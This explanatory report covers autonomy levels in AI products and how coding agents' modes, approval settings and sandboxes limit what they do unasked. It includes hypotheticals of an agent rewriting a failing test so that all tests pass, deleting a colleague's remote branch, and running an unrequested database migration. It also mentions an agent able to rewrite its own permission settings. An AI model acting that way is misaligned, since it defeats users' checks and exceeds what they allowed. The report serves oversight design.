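# Graduated autonomy in AI products: levels from autocomplete to agent modes, and whether they keep users safe

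## What does it mean for an AI product to have levels of autonomy?

Some AI products let people choose how much the software does before a person has to make the next decision. Coding tools show this range most clearly. When a programmer types half a line, the tool suggests the rest in grey and adds it to the file only if she presses a key to accept it. She can also tell the same tool that customers of her online shop keep losing their baskets, and ask it to find and fix the fault anywhere in the project. The tool then searches a few hundred files, edits four of them, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and edits again. She makes a decision every few seconds when completing lines, but may make only two for the whole repair, one at the start and one at the end.

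An *autonomy level* is how much a product does between one human decision and the next. The level may be set by the user, a company's administrator or the vendor. In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the name "autonomy slider" to a control that lets the user set the level for each task. A lower level can make a product safer by giving a person more chances to catch mistakes, but only if the person is paying attention. The benefit also depends on what each decision covers, which a level number often leaves vague.

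### Models, agents and tool calls

Both uses rely on a *language model*, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file, for example. Developers therefore connect it to ordinary software that checks the model's output for requests in an agreed format, such as to open a file, run a command or load a web page. The software carries out each request, known as a *tool call*, and returns the result to the model as more text. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in several steps this way, choosing each tool call based on the result of the last one.

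*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows how vendors' definitions differ. OpenAI defines agents as systems that do tasks "independently" for the user, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. An agent that chooses every step itself but asks permission before each one fits Anthropic's definition well and OpenAI's poorly. The confusion affects users too. The paper cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to issue prompts because they could not tell how far the agent would go, a problem the study called "prompt gambling".

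Diffs and approval prompts give the person something to decide on. A *diff* shows which lines of a file the agent added, removed or changed, so a reviewer can skip the unchanged lines. An *approval prompt* appears before the agent takes an action, such as deleting a folder, and lets the person allow or refuse it. People often read a diff after the edit, when they can still discard it. Reviewing afterward doesn't help with a sent email or a deleted database, so those actions need approval first.

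### Capability is not permission

Autonomy is what a model may do before a person decides, whereas capability is what it can do. People confuse the two because they have tended to rise together, but they don't have to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice the developer makes. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre agent can run unattended if its job is simple and well-bounded.

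Human organisations already separate capability from permission. Many employees could competently sign a contract but still have to ask first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a review procedure at ExxonMobil. Reviewers rate each system from C1 to C5 for capability and from A1 to A5 for allowed autonomy. The capability rating limits how much autonomy they can allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one, and if even A1 is too risky, they send the application back for redesign.

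One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in the data that drilling sensors send. It rates C4 because it can take a request, locate the gaps, work out their cause from the logs and start a repair job. The company runs it at A3, with a person watching the results and approving consequential actions, because a badly judged repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. A second system, rated C3, helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It may only give advice (A2), because a mistake in sizing equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down the well.

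These decisions depend mostly on whether someone can reverse the action. Zheng and colleagues classify a coding agent's commit (a saved set of changes that a programmer can roll back) as reversible and a control command to a chemical process as irreversible. Their evidence is two deployments described by the company's own staff, who give no figures on errors or accidents. It shows that a large firm can run such a procedure, but not whether the procedure prevents harm.

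The two papers also differ on weak systems. Zheng and colleagues cap a simple forecasting model at A1, however harmless its job, while Feng and colleagues would let a limited agent run alone on a small task. The second view seems closer to how people treat software in general. Nobody supervises a spell-checker, for example, because it can do so little damage.

### Three settings inside one level

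When a product moves a user "up a level", it often changes three settings together:

- **Scope**: how large a piece of work the person hands over, from a line to a whole project.
- **Approval**: which actions wait for a person's yes.
- **Reach**: which files, accounts and network addresses the agent's environment lets it touch.

These can vary independently. Suppose the programmer hands over the entire repair of the vanishing-baskets bug and switches off every approval prompt, but runs the agent on a copy of the project, on a machine with no internet connection and no passwords. The worst likely outcome is a ruined copy and a wasted afternoon. Now suppose she asks only for a count of the baskets that vanished yesterday. She again switches off the prompts, but gives the agent her own login to the shop's live database, which allows it to delete data as well as read it. One wrong command can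 now destroy customer records, so the count is more dangerous than the repair even though it is a much smaller task.

In a third arrangement, the AI still does the big repair on the live database, but it asks her before every command. Safety then depends on how carefully she is still reading by the fortieth prompt.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends heavily on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but its autonomy is high if it runs in the background all day, processing sums without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. Commercial products also use separate controls, with approval modes to set when an agent must ask permission and restricted environments to limit what it can access.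 *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes both controls in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its user. The agent needs approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, and it works inside a hosted virtual computer whose command terminal has limited network access.

### Older scales: undersea arms and cars

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how a person should share work with a computer when operating remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten-level scale runs from a human who makes and carries out every decision to a computer that acts by itself and informs the human only if it decides to. Two of the middle levels will be familiar to users of coding agents. At level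 five, the computer acts once the person approves, as with an approval prompt. At level six, it acts unless the person stops it in time.

A single scale hides too much because it treats "the work" as one thing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), one of whom had co-written the original scale, raised this objection in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For example, a coding agent that reads the whole project and diagnoses the fault unaided, but may only propose a change, has a high level of automation for gathering and analysis and a low level for execution.

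Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, another human-factors researcher, agreed with him that even models of this richer kind may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. A system's position on a scale of autonomy describes how designers divided the work between people and the machine, but it is weak evidence about whether people do their share.

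The best-known levels of autonomy are those for cars, defined in the J3016 standard from the engineering body SAE International. SAE International (2021) sets out six levels. Level 0 features only warn the driver or help for a moment. Level 1 features steer or control speed, and Level 2 features do both. At Levels 3 and 4 the car drives itself under limited conditions, and at Level 5 under all conditions. Choi's *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* notes that the driver remains in charge up to Level 2. At Level 3 a person must still take over when prompted, but at Level 4 nobody has to. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) reports that the 2021 revision, produced with the International Organization for Standardization, added language to clarify the boundary between Levels 3 and 4.

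Autonomy levels suit cars better than office software because the task is always driving, so its scope hardly varies. But levels for cars also fail to capture something like reach. A car that can drive itself only in "limited conditions" gets the same level whether those conditions cover one quiet business park or every motorway in a country.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define each level by the user's role. They keep the model, tools, computer and request the same across levels and change only that role. In each case, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Feng and colleagues classified the examples in the table themselves, based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

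| Level and role | What the user does | Control the product must offer | Example, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Operator | Plans and drives the work, calls on the agent for help | Invocation or approval before the agent acts | Microsoft Copilot, an assistant in office software |
| L2 Collaborator | Shares planning and execution, can take over at any point | Handover in both directions, a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator, an agent that used a web browser |
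| L3 Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences, asks for changes | Ways to give rich feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Google's report-writing tool |
| L4 Approver | Clears blockers and signs off consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition |
| L5 Observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off switch | Voyager, a research agent that plays Minecraft |

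Collaborators and consultants differ in what they can do when they are unhappy with the agent's work. A collaborator can edit the agent's draft or take over a section. A consultant may be unable to take over and instead pauses the agent and sends it a message. The agent asks a consultant (L3) for direction and an approver (L4) for a yes or no, and it asks an observer nothing. For example, before writing a final report, an L3 agent might ask what the report should achieve, while an L4 agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user only to approve or reject it.

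In mid-2025, both of the original framework's examples at L5 were research systems. Staufer and colleagues, in a survey that ran to the end of that year, put a product, Perplexity's web browser Comet, at L4 to L5. Once Comet had a request, it proceeded by itself and gave users no easy way to step in before it finished. The survey and the framework share an author.

Assigning a product to a role is harder than the table makes it look. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks with no human help, then adding help in stages, first approvals and then consultation, until the agent passes a threshold of success. The least human involvement it needs to pass determines its level. But this partly measures capability again. A clumsy agent designed to work alone would fail the unaided round and receive a lower level, even though its permissions hadn't changed. The test is useful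 for measuring how much help an agent needs, but it doesn't measure how much control its user has.

### The case against a single ladder, and for keeping one

People who rate real products seldom assign each one a single level. Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT Agent from L2 to L4, and note that within one chat product, ordinary conversation can be L1 while a "deep research" function is L3 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, a builder for business agents, scores L1 to L3 while someone is designing an agent and L5 once events such as a database change trigger that agent automatically. Because of such ranges, the researchers worry that a person typing into a familiar chat box may not anticipate which request will set off actions in the outside world.

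An agent can also have a low autonomy level but broad access. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, managed files and ran shell commands, which are typed instructions that can alter almost anything on a computer. They rated only L2 on Mirsky's six-level scale (L0 to L5) because they could not reliably do what L3 requires, which is to recognise when a task exceeds their competence and hand it over to a human. L2 is a sensible rating of their competence, but it does not mean they are low risk. An agent that can run shell commands and cannot reliably recognise its limits is a good candidate for close supervision.

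Ladders of autonomy levels leave out some possible kinds of agent. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomy into four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start new tasks, and to change how the team works together. The level also depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so one agent can hold different levels on the same day. If each authority is either present or absent, there are sixteen combinations, but the five levels in the paper's table use only four of them. For example, no level describes an agent that may start tasks on its own but must follow a fixed list of steps for each, though such an agent would be ordinary to build.

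In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the engineer Osmani (2026) lists features of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and also concludes that the features do not fit on a single scale. He proposes two axes: how far a single agent may go alone and how many agents a person coordinates. The number of agents is a separate setting from scope, approval and reach. Twenty agents that check in often can ask a person more questions in an hour than one that rarely checks in asks in a day.

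Osmani nevertheless describes six levels, which he thinks fairly represent how engineers move from steering an agent, to checking its work, to stepping in when something fails. Levels are also easy to follow, which matters because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, lawyers and risk officers have to apply these ratings alongside engineers, and people misapply or ignore a scheme they cannot follow. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, adopts the five user roles and requires stricter governance as the level rises. This is a reasonable way to do a first sort of hundreds of systems, provided someone then checks what each agent can access.

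Buyers can also use the roles as a checklist. If a vendor describes its users as approvers, a buyer can ask where the approval requests appear and who sets the conditions for them. But the roles don't measure danger directly. Feng and colleagues compare a hypothetical L5 agent that can earn money on its own with an L4 agent that can do so after one click of approval. In a safety test where no human can click, the L4 agent would appear less dangerous, even though the risks are similar in practice.

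As a remedy, they propose that an outside body issue a certificate setting the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer who gives the agent a new tool that can alter a database would have to renew the certificate.

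## What does a coding tool do at each level, from autocomplete to cloud agent?

The programmer with the online shop now has a more routine task, changing how it displays dates. The shop shows an order from 5 December as 12/05/2026, which customers in Europe read as 12 May, so she wants it to show "5 December 2026" instead. Twelve files contain code that formats dates, including the order page, the invoice and the confirmation email. One of the twelve should keep the old format because it writes a nightly list of parcels for a courier company whose computers accept only that format.

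She could do the job with Cursor, a code editor built around AI, or with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works inside other editors such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, but kept the software that runs the agents (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Existing users can keep their editor, agent sessions and other companies' models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *Cursor更名Grok Build*). The product's help pages still used the name Cursor in November 2026.

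The tools have offered six ways to do the job, though both vendors have cut back the editing of selected passages since 2025.

| Level | Who chooses the files | What she sees before anything takes effect | How she undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | She does, with hints about where to go next | The exact text | Undo key |
| Editing a selected passage | She does | A diff of the passage | Undo key |
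| Question and answer | The tool, for reading only | An answer, and nothing takes effect | Nothing to undo |
| Plan | The tool proposes, she can amend | A written plan | Amends the plan, or reverts the files after the build |
| Agent | The tool | Only her own request, by default | Rejects edits or restores an earlier version of the files |
| Cloud agent | The tool, on its own machine | A finished change, before it joins the main code | Turns the change down, or reverts it later |

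### Completing a line, editing a passage

With line completion, she opens the order page and starts typing the new format, and the tool suggests the rest in grey. She can accept the whole suggestion with Tab, accept it a word at a time, or reject it with Escape, according to Cursor's *Tab completion*. If the suggestion would rewrite existing code, it appears as a small diff beside the line, according to Cursor's 2025 documentation.

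Autocomplete now also works beyond the current line. After the user accepts a change, pressing Tab again moves the cursor to where the tool predicts the next edit will be. When a change in one file seems to require another elsewhere, the tool shows a small window with an option to go there.

She still sees each change before it enters the file. But after eleven near-identical corrections, she may press Tab out of habit on the twelfth, which could be the courier's list. She may also miss a file that the tool never suggested. Either mistake affects a line or two of text, and she can undo it if she notices in time.

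To edit a passage, she selects the code that formats the order date and types "write the month as a word". Cursor used to have a separate feature for this, called inline edit. According to FreeAcademy's *Keyboard Shortcuts and Efficiency Tips*, the feature showed the rewritten passage as a diff, which the user accepted with Tab or rejected with Escape.

Copilot's edit mode applied the same idea to several files. GitHub's *Copilot ask, edit, and agent modes* explains that the user picked the files and described the change, and Copilot showed her the diff before saving anything. For the date job, she would pick eleven files and leave out the courier's list. This protects her well if she remembers what the courier needs. If she forgets and includes the list, the diff gives her one more chance to notice, but the change of format it shows will look correct.

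### Asking first, planning first

Before changing anything, she could ask, "Where does the shop format dates, and does anyone outside the shop rely on them?" In Cursor's *Ask mode*, the agent searches the project and answers without editing files. If the answer includes code, she has to copy it across by hand, according to a 2025 reply in the forum thread *Suggested Inline Edits UI Button Not Appearing in Chat*. If the tool finds eleven of the twelve files but misses the invoice, she may still end up with two date formats in her shop, even though she made every edit herself.

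In Plan mode, she types "Show all dates as 5 December 2026." The agent reads the project and may ask her questions, then writes a plan she can edit, with file paths and references to the code. According to Cursor's *Plan mode*, coding starts when she clicks Build. GitHub's documentation describes a similar step in Copilot, where a "Start Implementation" button switches the chat to agent mode.

The change to the courier's list is probably easiest to catch here, because it is one line in a short plan instead of a few characters in a long diff. She only has to delete that line. The plan won't help if it describes the twelfth file as "export: update date format" and she doesn't think about who reads the export. Even if the plan is good, the agent can still make mistakes when it writes the code.

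Cursor's *Plan Mode* reference recommends that, if the result is wrong, the user revert the files, make the plan more specific and run it again instead of correcting the agent through further messages. In *Introducing Plan Mode*, Jai Smith wrote that most new features at Cursor begin with a plan and that planning had significantly improved the generated code. This is the company's account of its own experience, and he gave no figures.

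### Letting the agent do it

In Agent mode, she types the same sentence and the agent starts work immediately. According to Cursor's *Agent mode*, the edits take effect as the agent works. She can watch them in the diff view, reject the ones she doesn't want, or press Stop.

Suppose the shop has an automatic test that checks the courier's list for the old date format. The test fails after the agent changes all twelve files. The agent might treat the failure as a warning, as an attentive programmer would, or it might treat the test as out of date and rewrite it to expect the new format. Every test would then pass, but the project would have lost its only safeguard. She could find out by reading the diff of the test file, if she thinks to open it.

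GitHub's guide to Copilot warns that agent mode may change a file the user thought she had agreed to leave alone, or suggest a command she didn't expect. It ends by advising users to "always read the diff".

A diff shows only changes to files, but agents can also run commands. FreeAcademy's *Agent Mode* lists tests, package installations and database migrations among the commands that Cursor's agent can run. A migration is a script that changes how a database stores its contents. Suppose the shop's database stores order dates as text. The agent could treat those as part of "all dates" and run a migration that rewrites every past order. Whether it asks first depends on its approval settings.

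To undo the agent's work, she would click Restore Checkpoint, which reverses every change the agent made to her files after a given message. Because it restores only files, her code would again be written for the old dates while the database kept the new ones, and the shop could be worse off than before she clicked. To recover properly, she would need a database backup.

Cursor's Debug mode can also edit files. Cursor recommends it for bugs that are hard to reproduce and need evidence from the running program. One such bug might be an order that shows tomorrow's date only when the customer places it late in the evening. It is hard to rank Debug mode above or below Agent mode, because it suits a different kind of problem.

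### Sending the job to a cloud agent

A cloud agent works on its own remote machine, so the programmer can send her request from a phone or the chat program Slack and then close her laptop. The agent makes the change, tests it and returns a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes for someone to review before merging it into the project's main code. In *The next level of autonomy*, Cursor promises "merge-ready" pull requests and, under the slogan "Demos over diffs", videos, screenshots and logs so that the work can be checked quickly. The programmer can also take control of the agent's remote desktop and try out the shop there.

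A recording is a good way to check a visible change. She would see "5 December 2026" on the order page within seconds. But the courier's list doesn't appear on a page, so the recording could look flawless even if the list was wrong. The pull request still contains the diff, which she could read.

If she spots the error, she declines the pull request and the main code doesn't change. If she merges the request and the courier's computers reject that night's list, she can revert the code in the morning, but the parcels will still be late.

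Microsoft recommends Copilot's cloud agent for well-defined tasks that don't need the programmer's local environment. The most important fact for the date job, what the courier's computers accept, may not be written down anywhere in the project, even though the job sounds suitable for the agent. A programmer working line by line might remember that fact when she reaches the file, but to help a cloud agent she has to think of it before she starts.

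The cloud agent can't reach the files or passwords on the user's laptop, but it may still have access to any outside services she connects to it.

Cursor also sells "automations", which are cloud agents that start on a schedule or after an event, such as a new message in a bug-report channel. If a customer complains there about a confusing date, an agent could start the repair without anyone asking for it that day. The programmer made her decision weeks earlier, when she set up the trigger, and she makes her next one when the pull request arrives.

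### From checking text to checking finished work

The largest change across these levels is what happens if the programmer does nothing. When she uses the tool to complete a line or edit a passage, its text stays out of her files until she accepts it. In agent mode, the tool writes to her files directly, and its changes stay unless she rejects them. If she is too tired or hurried to review them, she keeps code she hasn't read.

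Vendors have reinforced this through small design choices. VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* release collapsed the list of changed files by default to leave more room for the conversation, though it still showed how many files and lines had changed. In early 2026, Cursor began showing diffs only in a separate review panel unless the user chose otherwise. It also made commits automatically accept any edits still waiting for review, according to Cursor's *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, so programmers who commit their work may accept edits they have not opened.

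Some users disliked losing the routine of accepting or rejecting each change. According to a support reply in the forum thread *Restoring Inline Functionality Pre-Update*, which linked the issue to a similar complaint with 386 likes, the default had moved to reviewing a whole session at once. The reply also listed three ways to get closer to the old behaviour: turning inline diffs back on, starting in Plan mode, or switching off the setting that lets the agent apply changes without asking.

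Cursor 3, released in spring 2026, went further with a new interface built around running many agents in parallel, though the traditional editor is still available. InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* quotes a user who objected that "this view makes you lose any connection to your code". Another user thought a single product could not offer both background agents and precise, moment-to-moment control without frustrating half its users.

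These complaints come from people who cared enough to post, so they don't show how most users feel. The new arrangement also has advantages. A person who clicks "accept" on twelve similar diffs one by one may check them no better than a person who reads all twelve at the end, and the second person can see whether the changes fit together. But reviewing at the end removes the guarantee that nothing takes effect before the user has looked at it.

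The total amount to check also grows. Tom Smith reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026) that verification was becoming the biggest bottleneck in AI-assisted software development. Grok Build's new Agents Window can run dozens or even hundreds of agents at once, according to 凤凰网, and nobody can read the output of hundreds of agents as it appears.

### Which modes have merged or gone since 2025

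The available modes have changed enough that a guide from 2025 is now misleading. Cursor removed Manual mode from its chat in July 2025, according to an unofficial copy of its changelog on Cursor Fan (2025). By September, Cursor's documentation listed Agent, Ask and a beta version of Custom, which let users create their own modes. Cursor added Plan mode that autumn. In November 2026, the list was Agent, Ask, Plan and Debug.

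Inline edit disappeared more recently. Cursor's help page on *Agent mode* mentioned no such change in August 2026, but by November it said a new workflow had replaced inline edit. The old shortcut, Cmd+K, now opens the agent with the selected lines attached to the request. An October thread on Cursor's forum was about the message "Cmd+K Has Been Retired".

Cursor describes the selected lines as a reference for the agent and doesn't mention a rule that confines it to them. So if the programmer selects one function and asks for a new date format, the agent may also change code elsewhere. This could help, since the other files need the same change, but the selection no longer limits what the agent edits.

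Copilot took a similar course. Its chat modes in VS Code used to be ask, edit and agent. In February 2026 Microsoft hid edit mode by default because agent mode could now do everything edit mode did, according to release notes reproduced by CoCalc. Microsoft then deprecated edit mode and planned to remove it in version 1.125, as NT Compatible's *Visual Studio Code 1.114 Update Fixes Chat Confusion And Search Speed* reported. Version 1.125 was released in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026).

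The built-in choices are now Ask, Plan and Agent. Copilot also has Autopilot, which VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* describes as a mode with its own workflow rather than a fourth built-in agent. For small edits, VS Code still recommends inline chat, which works inside the file, an option that Cursor users have lost.

Other companies have made similar cuts. JetBrains dropped Quick Edit from its editors in version 2025.3 and told a customer in the thread *No Edit option in AI Assistant* that agents now handled small, fast edits with better results. Google removed inline commands from its coding tool Antigravity. In *Is `inline commands` being deprecated?*, one user explained that the suggested replacement, reusable "skills", was not the same because the agent, instead of the user, decides when to use them.

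The older modes restricted the tool to files or lines the user had picked, and they showed her the result before saving it. An agent can produce any edit those modes could, as the vendors say, but it needs extra settings or instructions to provide the same restrictions and preview.

Users can rebuild some of it, because a mode is mostly a list of permitted tools with instructions attached. In Cursor's 2025 line-up, Agent had every tool and Ask had only the search tools. Microsoft lets Copilot users define a custom agent by choosing its tools, instructions and model. In its February 2026 release notes, reproduced by rvsweb, Microsoft suggested that people who missed edit mode start from that mode's definition. Few casual users are likely to do this.

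### Why Ask and Plan are not simply lower levels

Ask mode is safer because the agent can read the project but not change it, and the programmer then decides what to do with its answer. The agent can still take many steps without consulting anyone. To answer the question about dates, it might run several searches and open thirty files before it replies. Microsoft rebuilt Copilot's ask mode as an agent in February 2026. Ask, Plan and Agent seem to hand over more control in roughly that order, but an agent can do more between two human decisions during a long investigation in Ask mode than during a quick repair in Agent mode.

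In plan mode, the user approves a plan near the beginning. Once she clicks Build, an ordinary agent starts work, with the same ability to edit files and run commands. She may even leave it alone for longer. When Cursor introduced the mode in *Browser Controls, Plan Mode, and Hooks*, it advertised that planning "allows agents to run for significantly longer". Since early 2026 she has also been able to choose "Build in Cloud" and hand the approved plan to a cloud agent. In Feng and colleagues' terms, she is a collaborator while she edits the plan and may be little more than an observer while the agent carries it out.

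VS Code's *Understand AI agents* sorts the three modes by whether the user wants an explanation, a plan or an implementation, and lists what to review in each case. Users should check an explanation against the code it refers to, and a plan's approach and assumptions before approving it. After an implementation, they should review the changes, the test results and how the program behaves.

The best time to decide depends on when the programmer can learn the important facts. In the date job, she could know about the courier before any work starts, so deciding early takes little effort and prevents the whole problem. When nobody understands a bug, a plan written at the start is partly guesswork, and she may learn more by letting the agent experiment on a copy and judging what it finds.

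All this assumes that the software enforces each mode's restrictions, which it has not always done. In early 2026 Cursor fixed a fault in its command-line version that had let the agent use its editing tool in Plan mode. Another fix made Ask mode stay read-only even for users who had chosen to let the agent run everything without asking. Cursor's agents can also request a switch of mode mid-conversation, and users can approve particular switches in advance. If the programmer has pre-approved the switch from Ask to Agent, her question about dates could lead the agent to edit twelve files.

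## How do approval modes and sandboxes limit what an agent does unasked?

Suppose the programmer gives the date job to an agent on her own laptop and steps away. The agent reads and edits the invoice template. To write month names in several languages, it installs a *package*, a bundle of code that other people have published. Then, to tidy up, it deletes an old *branch*, a separate line of work, from the shared copy of the project on GitHub. A colleague may still have been using that branch, and restoring the programmer's own files won't bring it back.

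Two controls mostly determine how many of these steps need her approval. An *approval mode* is a setting that determines which actions run without an approval prompt. Anthropic calls it a permission mode and Cursor calls it a run mode. A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach.

### One tool call, from request to execution

A *standing rule* is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or refuse a type of action. Agents usually check the user's standing rules before they apply the approval mode, as Claude Code does according to Anthropic's documentation in late 2026. If she has told Claude Code to ask before any command that begins with "git push", she will see the branch deletion before it happens, because programmers usually delete a remote branch with a form of that command. If she has told it to refuse such commands,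 it refuses them in every mode.

When no rule matches an action, what happens next depends on the approval mode. In manual mode, the agent stops for the user's approval before most edits, commands and network requests. Auto mode allows edits inside the project and sends nearly everything else to *automated review*, in which a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges risky.

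The sandbox restricts commands as they run. In Claude Code, it is separate from the approval mode, and the user can combine the two. Cursor and Codex also use the sandbox to decide which commands need review. Commands that can work within its limits run immediately, while those that need more access go to a person or to automated review.

Under the settings that the vendors documented in late 2026 (September for Codex), the four steps would go like this:

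| Step | Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code, auto | Cursor, Auto-review | Codex, Ask for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a project file | Asks her | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Install a package | Asks her | Second model reviews it | Runs in the sandbox if it can, otherwise a second model reviews it | Asks her |
| Delete a remote branch | Asks her | Second model reviews it | Runs in the sandbox if it can, otherwise a second model reviews it | Asks her |

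Reading files doesn't change them, but it can expose private files elsewhere on the user's laptop. Claude Code's auto mode therefore asks the user the first time the agent tries to read something outside the project. Cursor allows such reads by default. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, a stricter setting that asks first has been available since 1 October 2026.

Permission to edit also has exceptions. All three products protect certain files inside the project, such as the tool's own settings and the folder that holds the project's version history. An agent that could freely rewrite those settings might change what it was allowed to do.

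The products differ most in how they handle installing the package. By default, Claude Code's reviewing model allows packages already listed in the project's requirements. A new date package isn't listed, so the model has to judge whether it fits her request. Cursor's sandbox allows access by default to the main public package sources, including npm and PyPI, so the installation may need no review. Codex blocks internet access for commands by default, so it has to request approval.

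What happens to the branch is harder to predict. Anthropic's default rules block force pushes, which overwrite shared history. They also block the deletion of lasting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Neither rule mentions remote branches, but the deletion rule would probably stop the agent from removing a colleague's branch. If the programmer had asked it to delete that branch by name, the rule would probably allow it.

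Cursor's sandbox also allows connections to GitHub by default. Its list of permitted addresses restricts where a command can connect, not what it does there, so a branch deletion that works within the sandbox's limits might never reach the second model. A team can protect its branches on GitHub itself, which works whichever tool its members use.

None of this helps with the courier's list. Changing its date format is an ordinary edit to a project file, which runs without review in three of the four columns. Approval modes sort actions by type, so they don't distinguish a wrong edit from a right one.

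### What each mode runs unasked

Claude Code has six modes, Cursor has three, and Codex offers three in its menu. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended in the Chinese edition of its permissions page, *权限*, that users begin most tasks with "Ask for approval". In the ChatGPT desktop app, users had to enable the other two modes in the settings before choosing them.

| Mode | What runs unasked | Use the vendor recommends |
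|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | High-stakes changes to live systems |
| Claude Code: accept edits | Also edits to project files, and commands that copy, move or delete them | Reviewing the changes afterwards |
| Claude Code: plan | Reading and exploring, with no edits until she approves a plan | Working out a change before making it |
| Claude Code: auto | Reads, project edits and whatever the second model allows | Tasks whose general direction she trusts |
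| Claude Code: don't ask | What Manual runs unasked, plus actions she approved in advance | Automated pipelines and restricted environments |
| Claude Code: bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated machines without internet access |
| Cursor: Auto-review | Calls on her list, sandboxed commands and whatever the second model allows | Most people |
| Cursor: Allowlist | Calls on her list, and sandboxed commands if she turns the sandbox on | Predictable behaviour with a few trusted, repeated actions |
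| Cursor: Run Everything | Every tool call | People who accept the risk and want no prompts |
| Codex: Ask for approval | Reading, editing and routine commands within the project | Most tasks, as a starting point |
| Codex: Approve for me | The same, plus requests that a reviewing agent approves | Keeping routine work moving |
| Codex: Full access | Everything, including internet use and edits anywhere on the computer | Not recommended, except inside a container that is isolated already |

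The mode names can mislead. Despite its reckless-sounding name, "Don't ask" refuses every action that would otherwise have needed a prompt, so an unattended job carries on without anyone having to answer. "Accept edits" also accepts deletions inside the project. "Ask for approval" in Codex doesn't require approval for edits inside the project, whereas Manual mode in Claude Code does.

In plan mode, the software instructs the agent not to edit, but if the user starts Claude Code in a terminal with bypass permissions available, it doesn't block an edit the agent attempts. Approving a plan also changes the mode. The first option is normally to approve and continue in auto mode, so a programmer who wants to see each edit has to choose the option below it.

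### What still needs a yes in the most permissive modes

Even with bypass permissions on, Claude Code asks the user before running a deletion command that it recognises as aimed at a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, the project folder or the root of the disk. In a terminal, if nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code blocks the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks further deletions of this type without asking, until the user sends a new message.

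Claude Code also still asks before taking actions covered by the user's own "ask first" rules and before sending messages to the user's sessions on other machines. Recent versions let users switch off the prompt for critical folders too, through a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS". Anthropic advises using this setting only in an isolated environment whose contents the user can do without.

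Cursor's Run Everything mode is supposed to run every call, but three separate protections can still require approval for using browser tools, deleting files, and creating, changing or deleting files outside the project.

As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex described destructive calls to connected apps as always needing approval, but also described full access as having no approvals. OpenAI did not say which applied when they conflicted. Relying on the approval prompt without testing it first would be unwise.

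These exceptions mostly protect the user's own computer. The colleague's branch is on GitHub, so with bypass permissions on, the agent could probably delete it without asking unless the programmer had written a rule about it.

### Why a sandbox is different from an approval

An approval prompt lets the programmer decide whether an action runs, and a sandbox limits what the action can damage once it runs. If she approves something harmful by mistake, the sandbox still applies.

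When an agent asks to install a package, the approval prompt shows the user a short command with the package's name. The installation may then run scripts written by the package's publisher, which the user is unlikely to read before approving. In a sandbox, the operating system applies the same limits to the command and to any programs it starts. On a Mac, for example, Cursor and Codex both use Apple's Seatbelt system to do this. A script that tries to write to the user's family photos fails even if the user approved the installation and neither the agent nor the reviewing model flagged a problem.

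In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Bolin (2026) describes OpenAI's sandbox as enforcing user-controlled limits on file and network access. Bolin presents it as one layer among several, added because running commands on people's computers is risky and is one of the things Codex does most.

Automated review is closer to an approval than to a sandbox, because it also depends on the reviewer making the right judgment each time. Snowflake, a data company with its own coding agent, warns in *Permission modes* that auto mode "isn't a security boundary", since the model's decisions are probabilistic and can be wrong. The company advises against making auto mode the only control in a sensitive environment.

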